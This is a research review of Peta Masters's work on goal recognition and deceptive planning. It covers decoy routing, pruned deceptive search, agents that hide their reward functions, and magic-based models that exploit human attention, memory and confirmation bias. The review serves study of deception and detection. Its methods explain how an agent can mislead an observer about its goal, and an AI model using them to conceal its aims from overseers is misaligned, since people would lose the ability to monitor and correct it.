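# Peta Masters on deceptive planning and goal obfuscation in AI agents

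## Peta Masters and the problem of recognising a goal from behaviour

Peta Masters is a computer scientist at King's College London who studies how an agent can hide its goal from an observer, and how an observer can see through the attempt. The observer, which may be a person or a program, watches what the agent does and estimates how likely each possible goal is. Computer scientists call this task goal recognition. Masters began her research with this task, since anyone who plans to mislead an observer needs some model of how the observer draws conclusions.

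Masters came to the subject late. In a candidate's statement for a board election at AAMAS, a leading conference on autonomous agents, she describes working for years as an actor and writer before starting her academic life through Open Universities Australia, an online degree provider. She took her doctorate at RMIT University in Melbourne under Sebastian Sardina and Lin Padgham, with a thesis on goal recognition and deception in path-planning. Her first research post, at the University of Melbourne, dealt with deceptive AI and magic. Her second, at King's College London, dealt with why people come to trust autonomous systems, sometimes when they shouldn't. An undated King's profile page lists her as a UK Intelligence Community Postdoctoral Research Fellow, on a two-year fellowship from the Royal Academy of Engineering. Her 2026 work still gives King's as her affiliation.

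### Inferring a goal from costs

Older goal-recognition programs compared an agent's actions with a library of stored plans and inferred the goal from the best match. But somebody had to write the library, and in a city or at sea there are practically unlimited routes from one place to another. Between 2007 and 2010, three groups independently replaced the library with a planner, a program that finds the most efficient sequence of actions for reaching a given goal. Masters built on the version that Miquel Ramirez and Hector Geffner published in 2010.

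Masters and Sardina explain in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition for Path-Planning* (2017) that this method runs two planning tasks for every candidate goal. One finds the lowest-cost plan that includes everything the observer has seen the agent do. The other finds the lowest-cost plan that avoids at least part of it. The observer subtracts the second cost from the first, and the lower the result, the more likely the goal. If someone's steps so far lie on a direct route to the bank but would be a detour on the way to the station, the bank is the better guess. A formula then turns these results into probabilities that add up to 1, using an adjustable number, β, to set how heavily a departure from the lowest-cost plan counts against a goal.

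The second task takes the most computation. Ordinary route-finding programs cannot plan "without these observations", and the observer must repeat the calculation for every goal after each new sighting of the agent.

Masters and Sardina applied the method to path-planning, where the observer tries to work out where an agent is heading on a map. They simplified it twice, first by replacing the optimal plan that avoids the observations with the optimal route from the start to the goal, whatever it passes through. They proved that this makes no difference if the agent has already strayed from the optimal route, because that route then avoids the observations anyway, or if another route is equally good. The results differ only when every optimal route to a goal passes through the places where the observer saw the agent.

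Ramirez and Geffner had considered the simpler subtraction and rejected it because of a case like this. An agent on a grid walks due north, with one goal straight ahead and two others off to the sides. Its steps so far are consistent with a cheapest route to any of the three. Only the goal ahead has a single cheapest route, which costs 10, and the next best costs 12. The original method therefore gives that goal −2 and the others zero, which fits the intuition that an agent walking north is heading for the goal to the north. Masters and Sardina answered with a map on which one goal has two cheapest routes and another has 3,003. If having fewer routes makes a goal a better explanation, the first goal should rate much higher, yet the original formula rates them equal. Their example shows that the formula does not capture the intuition in general, but it does not refute the intuition itself.

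Their other simplification removed the agent's history. The cheapest route through the observed points is made up of the path so far and the cheapest way on from here. The cost of the path so far is the same whichever goal the agent has in mind, so it drops out when the observer compares goals. What remains is the cost difference in the form Masters has mostly used since:

cost difference = (cheapest cost from the current position to the goal) − (cheapest cost from the start to the goal)

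An agent could be heading for either of two goals, A and B, which each cost 10 to reach from the start. It is now 3 from A and 5 from B. The cost difference is 3 − 10 = −7 for A and 5 − 10 = −5 for B, so A is the likelier goal. If probability is proportional to e^−(cost difference), the scores are e^7 and e^5, which give A a probability of about 0.88 and B about 0.12. Including the cost already spent doesn't change these probabilities. If the agent spent 12 to get here, the cost differences become 5 and 7, and if it spent 40, they become 33 and 35. The probabilities stay the same because they depend only on the gap between the two cost differences, which is always 2.

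This example uses the plain exponential formula from *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour* (2026), by Masters, Gallagher and colleagues. In 2017 Masters and Sardina still converted costs with Ramirez and Geffner's S-shaped curve, which flattens at large negative values. With β at 1, that curve would give A 0.501 and B 0.499 here, which is the right order but shows almost nothing about how strongly the evidence favours A.

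Since the result depends only on the start and the current position, an observer that knows the entrances and possible destinations can compute it in advance for every point on the map. Masters and Sardina describe the output as a heat map. *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) gives the example of airport security staff who want to know whether a traveller is heading for a particular gate. The usual approach would be to track the traveller through the airport, recalculating all the way. With a heat map, staff need only the door the traveller came in by and one sighting.

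### What the tests measured

Both papers tested the formulas on *StarCraft* landscapes and floor plans of connected rooms from a public collection of benchmark maps. For the 2019 article, Masters and Sardina set up 774 problems. A search program generated a path to the real goal, sometimes optimal and sometimes suboptimal, and the recogniser received 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the path's points, taken either in sequence from the start or at random.

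The simplified formulas were much faster. On landscapes, when the agent followed an optimal path and the first 80 per cent of it was visible, the original method took 56 seconds on average, the simpler subtraction 1.9 and the single-position formula 1.5. On the room plans, the original method often ran past a three-minute limit, while the other two took around three seconds. In a maze with only one route to the goal, no path avoided the observations, so the original method's subtraction returned minus infinity and gave no answer. The simplified formulas identified the right goal within five thousandths of a second.

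Some of the gap probably comes from the implementation. Masters and Sardina had to build the original method by modifying a standard search program, and their version wasted time reaching the same final observation by many different routes. The exact ratios therefore mean little, but the simplified formulas still avoid the hardest part of the calculation.

The simpler subtraction gave exactly the same probabilities as the original method wherever the original finished. The single-position formula always ranked the same goal first, or joint first, but its probabilities usually differed, matching for the target goal in at most 17 per cent of cases in any test condition. Adding a large constant to the cost differences raised the match to between 8 and 83 per cent, and the remaining mismatches averaged about 0.05 or less. These tests mostly measured accuracy as agreement with Ramirez and Geffner.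 They provide little evidence about how early a recogniser picks out the true goal, and none about human travellers.

### The assumptions underneath

All these formulas rely on the rationality assumption that an agent takes an optimal or nearly optimal route to its goal. A traveller who wanders off for coffee violates this assumption harmlessly, and the single-position formula works again as soon as the wandering ends. An agent that knows about the observer may violate the assumption on purpose.

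*What's the Context?* (2021), by Masters and Mor Vered, identifies 20 assumptions in research on this kind of goal recognition, many of them unstated. (Vered, of Monash University, had earlier developed a rival formula.) Rationality is one of the 20, and researchers use the word "rational" in two ways. Some mean an agent that always follows an optimal plan, while others mean one that tries to but sometimes falls short. Researchers also usually judge the agent by the observer's measure of what is optimal, so a driver who goes a long way round to avoid a toll looks irrational to an observer that counts only miles.

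The word "noise" causes similar trouble because it can mean either a faulty sensor reporting something that never happened or an agent really taking a clumsy route. A recogniser that handles clumsy routes may fail on false reports, but a reader could easily assume that it handles both.

Masters and Vered found that the assumptions a paper leaves unstated are usually the simplest ones. These are that there is one agent with one unchanging goal, that the surroundings stay still, that the observer has an accurate map, and that the agent calculates costs from the same map. The agent is also assumed to behave as if nobody were watching, without trying to reveal or conceal its goal, which the field calls keyhole recognition. Among the published systems they compared, only the work of Chris Baker and colleagues explicitly handled an agent that changes its goal. Masters and Vered also knew of no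 deceptive planner built on goal recognition that allowed for a suspicious observer, and they counted Masters's own among those that assume an unsuspecting one. When a paper claimed an ability without demonstrating it, they accepted the claim, so the real gaps are probably wider than their comparison suggests.

### Agents that behave erratically

Masters and Sardina had by then tried to relax the rationality assumption. They first had to define irrational behaviour for an observer who does not know the goal. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) uses the example of a cook who may be making fried eggs, boiled potatoes or chicken soup. Peeling potatoes is wasteful if the goal is eggs and sensible if it is potatoes, so the observer cannot tell from this whether the cook is irrational. Heating the oven helps with none of the three dishes. Getting out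 the frying pan, then peeling potatoes, then opening a can of soup does not make sense under any one goal either. Masters and Sardina therefore call one course of behaviour strictly less rational than another if it costs more whichever goal the agent has.

Existing formulas handled such behaviour badly. In one test, an agent on a small grid with three goals headed straight for the first and then walked in loops, returning each time to the same cell. Ramirez and Geffner's formula, with β at 0.1, raised the first goal's probability with each loop, from 0.42 on the first visit to the cell to 0.47 on the second and 0.48 on the third. This happened because the formula's S-shaped curve reduces the leading goal's score proportionally more than the others, and the reduction shrinks as wasted cost mounts. The rival formula, from Vered and two colleagues, divides the lowest cost of reaching a goal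 by the lowest cost of reaching it through the observations. As wasted cost mounted, it increasingly favoured whichever goal was farthest from the start.

Masters and Sardina took a part from each. They dropped the S-shaped curve for a plain exponential, and they used Vered's ratio to measure how sensibly the agent was behaving:

rationality measure = the highest value, over all goals, of (cheapest cost from start to goal) ÷ (cheapest cost from start to goal through the observations)

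The measure equals 1 while the agent is on a lowest-cost route to at least one goal, and falls towards zero as its route becomes less efficient for every goal. Masters and Sardina raise the measure to a chosen power (2 in their tests) and use the result as β, so that each goal's probability is proportional to e^−(β × cost difference).

In the example of A and B, an agent that reached its position at a cost of 7 is still on a cheapest route to A, so β is 1 and A's probability stays at 0.88. If the path so far had a cost of 12, the best ratio is 10/15, β falls to 0.44 and A's probability falls to 0.71. At a cost of 40, the ratio is 10/43, β is about 0.05 and A's probability is 0.53, barely above even odds. The single-position formula had made the agent's history unnecessary, but here it matters again. An observer can still read the order of the goals off a heat map, but needs the cost of the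 path so far to know how far to trust that order.

In the looping test, the new formula gave the first goal a probability of 0.98, then 0.58, then 0.43, and by the tenth visit 0.34, close to an even split among three goals. In a second test, the agent followed a zigzag path. The table shows the probability of the leading goal at five successive points.

| Point on the path | Leading goal | Ramirez and Geffner (β = 1) | Masters and Sardina |
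|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 2 | third | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| 3 | second | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| 4 | first | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| 5 | third | 0.61 | 0.36 |

The older formula swings from rating one goal nearly certain to rating another nearly certain. The newer formula always ranks the goals in the same order as the older one, so its top goal changes just as often, but the probability it gives that goal keeps falling, except for a rise at the fourth point.

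These are hand-made illustrations on a small grid, so the general case rests on the proofs, and one of the results is too strong. Masters and Sardina state that the gap in probability between any two distinguishable goals shrinks as behaviour becomes strictly less rational. But in their own looping test, the gap between the second and third goals grew from about 0.02 to 0.16 after the first loop, because both gained probability from the leading goal. If the wasted cost is the same for every goal, the ratio between any two probabilities does move closer to 1, which is enough for the practical purpose.

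The measure also fails to detect deception while an agent follows an optimal route to a decoy. The agent scores a perfect 1 until it turns aside, and the recogniser will be confident in the wrong goal until then. Masters and Sardina left for future work the question of how confidence should return once an erratic agent gets back on course.

They returned to the subject in "Expecting the Unexpected", a 2021 article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Masters and colleagues cite it in 2026 when noting that goal recognition can flag the problem of non-rational behaviour but still cannot solve it. A guard alerted in this way might look more closely, but would not know from the alert which door to protect, or whether the person on the screen is plotting, drunk or lost.

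In *Goal-Intention Recognition*, Sardina calls deception the dual of the recognition problem, meaning that an agent can use the same model to try to defeat the observer. Masters and Sardina's *Deceptive Path-Planning* (2017) takes its terms from the deception theorists Barton Whaley and J. Bowyer Bell, who divide deception into simulation (showing something false) and dissimulation (hiding what is real). An agent heading for B is simulating when it is at distance 3 from A and 5 from B, because the observer rates A as the more likely goal. If it is at distance 4 from both, the observer can only guess, so the agent is dissimulating without suggesting anything false.

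## Formal models of deceptive planning and their computer tests

In *Deceptive Path-Planning*, Masters and Sardina imagine a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An observer plans to send an assassin as soon as the destination becomes clear, so the convoy needs a route that hides the destination for as long as possible. Because the observer uses cost-based goal recognition, the convoy's planner can calculate what the observer will believe at every point on the map.

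### Measuring deception

A step is truthful if the observer rates the real goal above every other goal, and deceptive otherwise. Ties count as deceptive because the assassin's controller would have to guess. The convoy finally stops at its destination in full view, so every path ends truthfully and has a last deceptive point, after which all steps are truthful. Masters and Sardina call a path strongly deceptive if every step up to that point is deceptive, and weakly deceptive if some earlier steps are truthful.

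They measure deception by its magnitude, density and extent. Magnitude is the strength of the deception at a single step. For simulation, it is the probability of the likeliest decoy minus the probability of the real goal. For the earlier agent that was bound for B but seemed to be heading for A, that is 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76. For dissimulation, Masters and Sardina use Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty:

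H = −Σ P(g) × log₂ P(g), summed over all goals g

Their printed formula omits the minus sign, so a more uncertain observer would get a lower score. Entropy is 1 bit if two goals are equally likely and about 0.53 bits if their probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If all five of the convoy's destinations are equally likely, it is 2.32 bits.

Density is 1 divided by the number of truthful steps on the path. Extent, the paper's main focus, is how close the agent comes to its real goal before the deception ends.

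Counting steps is a poor way to measure extent. Masters and Sardina compare a path whose last deceptive point is at step 312, with 200 steps still to go, and another where it comes at step 203, with 10 to go. The agent on the longer path deceives for longer, but then has to travel 20 times as far in plain sight. An agent could even circle a decoy indefinitely and never get any closer to its goal. Sarah Keren and colleagues had met the same difficulty in work on redesigning maps to make goals easier to recognise, and had dealt with it by putting a budget on the path. Masters and Sardina instead ignore the distance travelled and ask how much of the journey is complete:

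path completion = (cheapest cost from the start to the goal) − (cheapest cost from the current position to the goal)

If the goal is 10 from the start and the agent is now 4 away, path completion is 6, whether the agent has travelled 6 or 60 to get there. Path completion is the cost difference with its sign reversed. A step is therefore deceptive when path completion for some decoy is at least as high as for the real goal.

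### How close an agent can get

An agent cannot keep this up all the way. Masters and Sardina work out where it must stop from three costs: a, from the start to the real goal; b, from the start to the decoy; and c, between the two goals. Somewhere on a cheapest route between the goals there is a tipping point where the observer rates them equally. If that point is at cost r from the real goal, it is at c − r from the decoy. Setting the two cost differences equal gives:

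r − a = (c − r) − b

r = (c + a − b) ÷ 2

Leaving the route between the goals doesn't help the agent, since any other point at the same distance from the real goal is at least as far from the decoy. Masters and Sardina calculate r for every decoy and take the lowest value. Inside that distance, the observer always rates the real goal the most likely. They call the actual limit on a given map the radius of maximum probability. It may be slightly larger than the calculated value, because a grid may have no cell at exactly that distance.

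If both goals are 10 units from the start and 8 from each other, the radius is 4, so deception can last for at most 6 of the 10 units. If the decoy is instead 14 from the start, the radius falls to 2 and the limit rises to 8. A decoy farther from the start works better because the same position represents more progress towards it. When the agent is 2 units from the real goal and 6 from this decoy, it is 8 units closer to each than it was at the start.

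If the decoy is 18 from the start, the real goal lies on one of the shortest routes to it and the radius is zero, so the observer can't tell which is the real goal until the agent stops. If the decoy is only 2 from the start, on the way to the real goal, the radius is 8 and the deception ends at the decoy. A planner can use the formula to choose the best decoy without calculating any probabilities. The formula also gives the planner a target, just outside the radius on the way from the real goal to that decoy.

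### Four strategies compared

The simplest strategy is to go to the decoy first and then to the real goal. A person would probably see through this once the agent reached the decoy and kept going, but the goal-recognition program is deceived until the agent reaches the target point. A shorter route goes directly to the target point and then to the goal, although the agent may take truthful steps on the way. Masters and Sardina tried to reduce the number of truthful steps by making the search program favour positions nearer the decoy. Their last strategy discards every truthful position before the target point and finds the shortest path through the remaining positions.

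They tested all four on 50 problems from two game maps, adding three goals at random to each. They cut each path off at the radius and checked at various points before the cutoff whether the observer was still deceived.

| Strategy | Average cost | Time | Deceptive at 10% | At 50% | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cheapest path | 215.9 | 0.208 | 78% | 40% | 22% | 12% |
| Decoy first | 375.2 | 1.378 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
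| Direct to target point | 245.2 | 1.997 | 92% | 76% | 62% | 74% |
| To target point, favouring decoy | 245.6 | 1.924 | 90% | 72% | 68% | 70% |
| Pruned search | 248.7 | 1423.8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Going to the decoy first made the path 74 per cent longer than the ordinary one. The pruned search produced a path that was only 15 per cent longer and was deceptive at every checkpoint. Favouring the decoy made little difference.

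The pruned search took about 6,800 times as long as the ordinary one because the program calculated the probabilities at each position during the search. On a familiar map, it could look them up in a heat map prepared in advance.

The pruned search's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the program removes truthful positions by design and was tested against the kind of observer it was designed for. The test mainly adds information about cost. The percentages also count a tie between a decoy and the real goal as a complete success, although the assassin's controller could still guess correctly in a tie. On a lowest-cost path, the single-position formula can rate a decoy level with the real goal but never above it, so most of the ordinary path's deceptive steps were probably ties.

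Masters and Sardina acknowledge that they simplify the problem by assuming the observer does not expect deception and believes the agent is rational. They consider both assumptions reasonable for a first or only encounter, but note that an observer who sees the same agent repeatedly might adapt.

### Hiding a reward function

The 2017 strategies need a map and a planner. Many agents instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. The reward function, which sets how much each outcome is worth, defines the agent's goal. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Liu, Yang and colleagues, including Masters, ask how such an agent can keep its reward function private. The observer knows the possible reward functions but not which one the agent is using.

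Their agents start with learned Q-values for each possible goal. A Q-value estimates the total future reward from taking an action and then acting as well as possible. The observer compares each action with the best one available for a given goal, and the more reward the agent gives up, the less likely the observer considers that goal. This replaces the comparison of path costs.

Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive agent. The first follows an ambiguity model. It considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal and chooses the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. It ignores decoy goals that no longer make sense, because it might otherwise zigzag between them. The second follows an irrationality model, based on Masters and Sardina's work on erratic agents. It scores each action as (1 − α) × its value for the real goal + α × its irrationality, so a higher α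 produces more behaviour that fits none of the goals.

They ran these agents and an honest agent on 40 path-planning maps and 10 maps from the video game *Pacman*. A simple goal-recognition program estimated the goal after every tenth of the path. The main measure was the probability of the most likely decoy minus that of the real goal, averaged over the path. It was −0.24 for the honest agent, −0.16 for the ambiguity model and −0.13 for the irrationality model with α at 0.3. It was −0.009 for the irrationality model with a higher α, which the paper gives as 0.5 in the description of the design and 0.6 in the results.

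All these averages are negative, so the observer still tended to favour the real goal. The deceptive agents reduced that goal's lead and, at the higher α, almost eliminated it. The evidence for the ambiguity model is fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.04 in one of three comparisons. The irrationality model deceived more but produced longer paths, some of them over four times as long as the honest one at the higher α.

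Liu and colleagues then replaced the program with 69 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told participants that the agent might be hiding its destination. Each participant saw 38 partial paths, chosen at random from a set of 480, and estimated how likely each destination was. The paths stopped a quarter, half or three quarters of the way along. Participants took 11.5 minutes on average, about 18 seconds a path, and earned $4.

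People did worse than the program, even with the honest agent. After a quarter of the path, their accuracy was close to chance. The deceptive agents were more effective with five possible goals than with three. They still misled people on average at the three-quarter mark, by which time the program's accuracy had usually recovered. With three goals, however, people judged the ambiguity model slightly more accurately than the honest agent at that mark. Liu and colleagues attribute this gap of under 3 percentage points to noise.

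The warning itself may have caused some of the errors. Early on, participants tended to favour the wrong goal even when the agent was honest, presumably because they suspected a trick. The study shows that warned people do not easily work out an agent's goal from a partial path. It is less clear how much of that difficulty came from the deceptive planning, especially as participants had little incentive to try hard.

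The ambiguity model was also inefficient to train and could not handle continuous actions, such as turning by any angle. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning in Model-Free Domains* (Lewis and Miller, 2023) introduced an agent that acted deceptively while it was still learning, so that it explored the situations that would matter later. This agent could handle continuous actions and outperformed a comparable version of the ambiguity model on deception, path cost and training efficiency.

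### Deception beyond maps

Masters returned to planners in *Domain-Independent Deceptive Planning* (2023), written with Price, Pereira and colleagues. It covers tasks such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and changes the definition of a truthful action. Under the 2017 definition, a tie between the real goal and a decoy was deceptive. Price and colleagues argue that an observer who has the real goal on a shortlist has not been deceived. They define an action as truthful if it could begin an optimal plan from the current situation to the real goal, even if it would serve other goals equally well.

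This definition has the advantage of not depending on any particular observer. But for the same reason, it can't establish what an observer will actually believe. Price and colleagues use it to calculate three figures for each plan:

- deceptive quantity = deceptive actions ÷ all actions
- deception cost = (cost of the plan − cost of the cheapest plan) ÷ cost of the plan
- deception score = deceptive quantity ÷ deception cost, or zero for a cheapest plan

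When every action has the same cost, the score is the number of deceptive actions divided by the number of actions beyond those in the shortest plan. In their example, the shortest plan takes 24 actions. A plan with 48 actions, 14 of them deceptive, scores 0.58 (14 ÷ 24), while one with 30 actions, 4 of them deceptive, scores 0.67 (4 ÷ 6). A plan with little deception can therefore score higher than one with much more if it adds few extra actions.

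On a plain grid, the score is almost uninformative. Each step away from the goal takes another step to undo, so each deceptive action adds exactly two steps to the plan and the score is always 0.5. In the grid tests, the three best approaches all averaged 0.50.

Price and colleagues tested twelve approaches, plus going to a decoy first. Four used landmarks, which are conditions that every successful plan must meet at some point, such as picking up the key to a locked room. An agent can mislead an observer by meeting the landmarks of a decoy. The other eight sent the agent through an intermediate situation chosen for its cost relative to several goals, such as a centroid, which has the lowest average cost to the goals, or a minimum covering state, which has the lowest maximum cost.

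The tests used ten problems in each of three settings: a grid with keys and locks, block-stacking and package delivery. Each problem had three possible goals. Two goal-recognition programs ranked the possible goals to identify the real one. One, called mirroring, compares the agent's actions with the best plan for each goal, and the other also uses landmarks. The table shows selected results for package delivery. The last two columns give the share of the plan during which each program failed to rank the real goal first.

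| Approach | Average plan cost | Deception score | Mirroring deceived | Mirroring with landmarks deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest plan | 13.7 | 0 | 44% | 40% |
| Decoy first | 21.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 91% |
| Decoy with most similar landmarks | 22.3 | 0.72 | 90% | 91% |
| Covering state for real goal and goal nearest the start | 16.0 | 0.85 | 69% | 54% |

The covering-state approach had the best deception score, but it deceived the programs far less than going to a decoy did. It took 66 seconds on average to generate a plan, compared with 1.4 seconds for the similar-landmarks approach. Across all three settings, higher-cost plans generally deceived the programs more. An agent that must limit plan cost might still prefer a covering state, which added 17 per cent to the cost of the lowest-cost plan, compared with 55 per cent for going to a decoy first.

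The programs also made many mistakes when there was no deception. On the grid, mirroring failed to rank the real goal first for 72 per cent of the optimal plan. Going to a decoy first raised this to 92 per cent, a modest gain. Adding landmarks made the difference larger, with 31 per cent for the optimal plan and 83 per cent for the decoy plan.

### Observers who intervene, learn or expect deception

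In all these computer tests, the observer only watches and never suspects deception. In *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025) let the observer place an obstacle in the agent's way. The observer chooses the spot it expects will lengthen the agent's journey most, so the agent tries to make it choose badly, which is not quite the same as hiding its goal. In one test, the agent feints to the right so that the observer blocks that side and leaves the shortest route open.

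Suttle and colleagues compared their method with older ones designed for a passive observer, though not with Masters and Sardina's. On one of their two grids, the older methods wasted effort on decoys that didn't affect where the observer would put the obstacle. The new method tended to do better when the observer intervened during a critical period, which was steps 1 to 5 on the first grid and steps 19 to 30 on the second. However, an older ambiguity method did better after step 26 on the second grid, and results outside the critical periods were mixed. This observer is more dangerous than the one in the convoy example but no more suspicious, because it still expects the agent to take a nearly optimal route.

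Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, take up Masters and Sardina's caveat about repeated sightings. Their observer is a neural network that predicts the goal from roughly the first half of each journey and afterwards learns the full route and true destination. The 2021 ambiguity model did relatively well at first, but it kept to much the same path, which the observer learned to recognise over 400 journeys. Cao and colleagues' own planner adjusts after every journey and also allows for how the observer is learning. The observer gave the real goal a lower probability against this planner than against any rival, though the planner's paths were slightly longer. However, the planner had a large advantage because after each journey it received the probabilities that the observer had given to each goal, which a real convoy would rarely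 know.

An observer who expects deception, and knows that the convoy always visits a decoy first, can rule out the first stop as the real destination. Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Path Planning: A Bayesian Game Approach*, model this as a game between an attacker with one of two possible targets and a defender who must keep committing resources to one or the other. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy.

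The attacker's solution is to randomize its route with suitable probabilities. Suppose the defender initially gives the two targets probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. An attacker bound for the less likely target always takes a deceptive route, and one bound for the likelier target follows the same route for most of the way with probability 2/3. Since 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.4, a defender who sees an attacker on the shared stretch should consider both targets equally likely, even if the defender knows the attacker's strategy.

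The defender commits resources to the more likely target only in proportion to the new progress the attacker makes towards it. When the attacker makes no new progress, the resources go to the other target. An attacker whose real goal is the more likely target then gains nothing, on average, from any detour.

In one example, this defender placed an average of 11.4 units of resources on the true target, against 11 for a defender who took the attacker's movements at face value. Rostobaya and colleagues also generated 200 random maps at each of several obstacle densities. The equilibrium attacker did better than attackers who stayed ambiguous or headed for a decoy, and ambiguity worked better than the decoy. The researchers took both simpler strategies from earlier work on robot motion, so the result does not directly test the 2017 pruned search. In *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation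 Games* (2026), the defender instead misleads the attacker by placing resources on decoys.

Expecting deception did not always help the defender. On the map without obstacles, the trusting defender made the same choices as the strategic one and did equally well.

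## Stage magic and experiments with human observers

Magicians seem able to deceive audiences who expect to be deceived and could, in principle, see everything that happens. AI researchers, by contrast, often assumed that an agent could deceive an observer only if something was out of sight or the observer suspected nothing. This difference led Masters, Michael Kirley and Wally Smith, at the University of Melbourne, to study stage magic. Magicians can rely on people noticing only part of what is in front of them and remembering even less, and people do so predictably enough that the same routine works on one audience after another.

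In the Princess card trick, a spectator silently memorises one of five cards. The magician removes a card and shows four cards, and the memorised one is missing. The spectator has paid attention to only that card, so doesn't notice that the other four have changed too. Other tricks, such as the vanishing-ball trick, do depend on hiding something. The magician tosses a ball twice, then pretends to toss it again while keeping it in his hand. Most spectators report seeing the ball go up and never come down.

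### Predicting what a person will believe

A goal-recognition program can try to identify an agent's true goal or predict which goal a human observer will think the agent has. Researchers had mostly used the same formulas for both tasks. Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) separated them in the conference paper *Extended Goal Recognition*, and Masters, Smith and Kirley (2021) developed the idea through nine magic tricks in a journal article subtitled *Lessons from Magic*. Extended goal recognition makes the mistakes a person would make, which Masters and colleagues acknowledge probably makes it worse at finding the true goal. But a deceiver could use it to plan a misleading route, and a robot designer could use it to check whether people will understand what a robot is doing.

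The first change concerns attention. An ordinary recogniser records every event it can detect. The extended one records only one event at each moment, the one with the highest score:

attention score = (magnitude of the event ÷ total magnitude of all events at that moment) × relevance

Magnitude measures how eye-catching an event is, so an explosion rates higher than a firework, which rates higher than a cough. The magicians Penn and Teller exploit this in a version of the cups-and-balls trick with transparent cups. Penn juggles some foil balls, announces that this is misdirection, and then lifts a cup to reveal a baseball.

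Relevance measures how well an event fits what the observer already remembers. It reuses the rationality measure from Masters's work on erratic agents, so an event on a direct route to any known goal scores 1 and an event that makes every route longer scores less. If one event has magnitude 3 and relevance 0.5, and another has magnitude 2 and relevance 1, their attention scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the observer records the second, although the first is more eye-catching.

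In a test case from the conference paper, an agent takes an indirect route to its real goal while arranging a second series of sightings that leads straight to a decoy goal. Both series are equally eye-catching. The first decoy sighting has a relevance of 1 and the first real one 0.80, so the observer records the decoy sighting. By the third step, the observer gives the decoy goal a probability of 0.99. The observer in this case already counts the real goal as a possibility. Evidence for a goal that the observer hasn't thought of has even less relevance, which helps to explain why magicians rarely reveal how a trick will end.

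The model then makes memories fade. At every step, it multiplies the magnitude of each remembered event by a decay factor below 1, and drops the event once its magnitude falls below a threshold. With a factor of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.1, an event of magnitude 1 disappears at the fourth step and one of magnitude 8 at the seventh. In the journal article, the model also multiplies the decay factor by the event's relevance, so an event of magnitude 1 and relevance 0.5 disappears at the second step instead of the fourth.

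An observer may even forget where the agent began. The cost difference depends on the starting point, so an observer who measures from the first position they remember is solving a different problem. In the trick *Do As I Do*, for example, the magician and a spectator shuffle and swap two packs for so long that the spectator forgets which pack the chosen card came from.

### How a false belief survives

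The remaining changes model confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports an existing belief. The observer's probabilities after one step become the starting point for the next. The model also sets β, the weight given to the evidence, by how well the agent's latest move fits the goal the observer already favours:

β = e^(progress towards the favoured goal − cost of the move)

If the agent moves 4 units straight towards that goal, β is e^(4 − 4) = 1. If the same move brings it only 1 unit closer, β is e^(1 − 4) ≈ 0.05. β therefore gives full weight to a move that confirms the belief and almost none to one that contradicts it.

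Masters and colleagues tested the extended model on an agent that zigzags between the third and first of three goals before finishing at the second. When the agent arrived, the ordinary formula gave the second goal the highest probability, 0.49. The extended model gave it 0.04 and the third goal 0.96. They conclude that an agent can still deceive an observer within the radius of maximum probability. The radius still applies to the observer Masters and Sardina assumed, but a person may be easier to fool.

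They also present updating earlier beliefs as a more careful use of probability than starting afresh each time, which is doubtful because the formula counts early evidence repeatedly. At every step, it scores the whole remembered path, then multiplies the score by an earlier result that already reflects most of that path. In the earlier example of goals A and B, an observer with β at 1 gives A a probability of 0.88. If the agent stands still, the next two calculations raise this to 0.98 and 0.998, although the observer has learned nothing new.

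Real people may behave like this. In a 2016 experiment by Vered and two colleagues, participants ruled goals out too quickly, committed to one too soon and stuck with it after the evidence stopped supporting it. Masters and colleagues suggest that belief updating could explain part of this. They made calculations that are consistent with the experiment, but did not fit the model to its data or compare it with other explanations.

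### A game of hidden tokens

The journal article uses a game called MindTrails, which the Melbourne group designed to allow the kinds of deception found in magic. Player A uses two shuttles to place coloured tokens on a grid and tries to link two fixed points, called anchors, with a trail of red tokens. Player B tries to work out which anchors A is linking and block the trail. Both players see each token's colour as it arrives, but the token then lies face down. An empty shuttle passing over it briefly reveals the colour again.

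In the example, A is linking anchors 1 and 4 but wants B to suspect a trail between 2 and 5. During the first turn, the tokens arrive in pairs. If only one of a pair is red, B notices that one, and if both are red, B notices whichever fits better with the tokens already remembered. By the second turn, B has forgotten many of the colours, and A sends an empty shuttle over a red token on the false trail, as if by accident. Magicians call such a glimpse a convincer.

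The table shows the probabilities for these two trails out of six possible ones.

| Trail | Ordinary, turn 1 | Ordinary, turn 2 | Extended, turn 1 | Extended, turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchors 1 and 4 (real) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Anchors 2 and 5 (false) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

The extended observer considers the false trail nearly twice as likely as the real one, but is far from certain. The error comes partly from the assumption that any token that B has missed or forgotten may be red. In one calculation for the second turn, this assumption gave the false trail a cost difference of −5, when the true figure was −1.

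Masters and colleagues call these results indicative and say they had not yet run a formal experiment. Psychologists have good evidence that attention and memory fail in these ways, but nobody had shown that these formulas predict what people believe. A modeller must also choose the magnitudes and the decay factor. The model has no way to group actions into tasks, so it cannot represent a lesson from magic, that people tend to forget the individual actions in a task once it seems complete.

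A larger gap is that the formulas don't represent suspicion. Magic appealed to Masters partly because it works on people who expect a trick, yet the extended observer never considers that the agent may be staging what it sees. The model explains how an observer could miss the evidence, but not how someone who suspects deception would interpret it.

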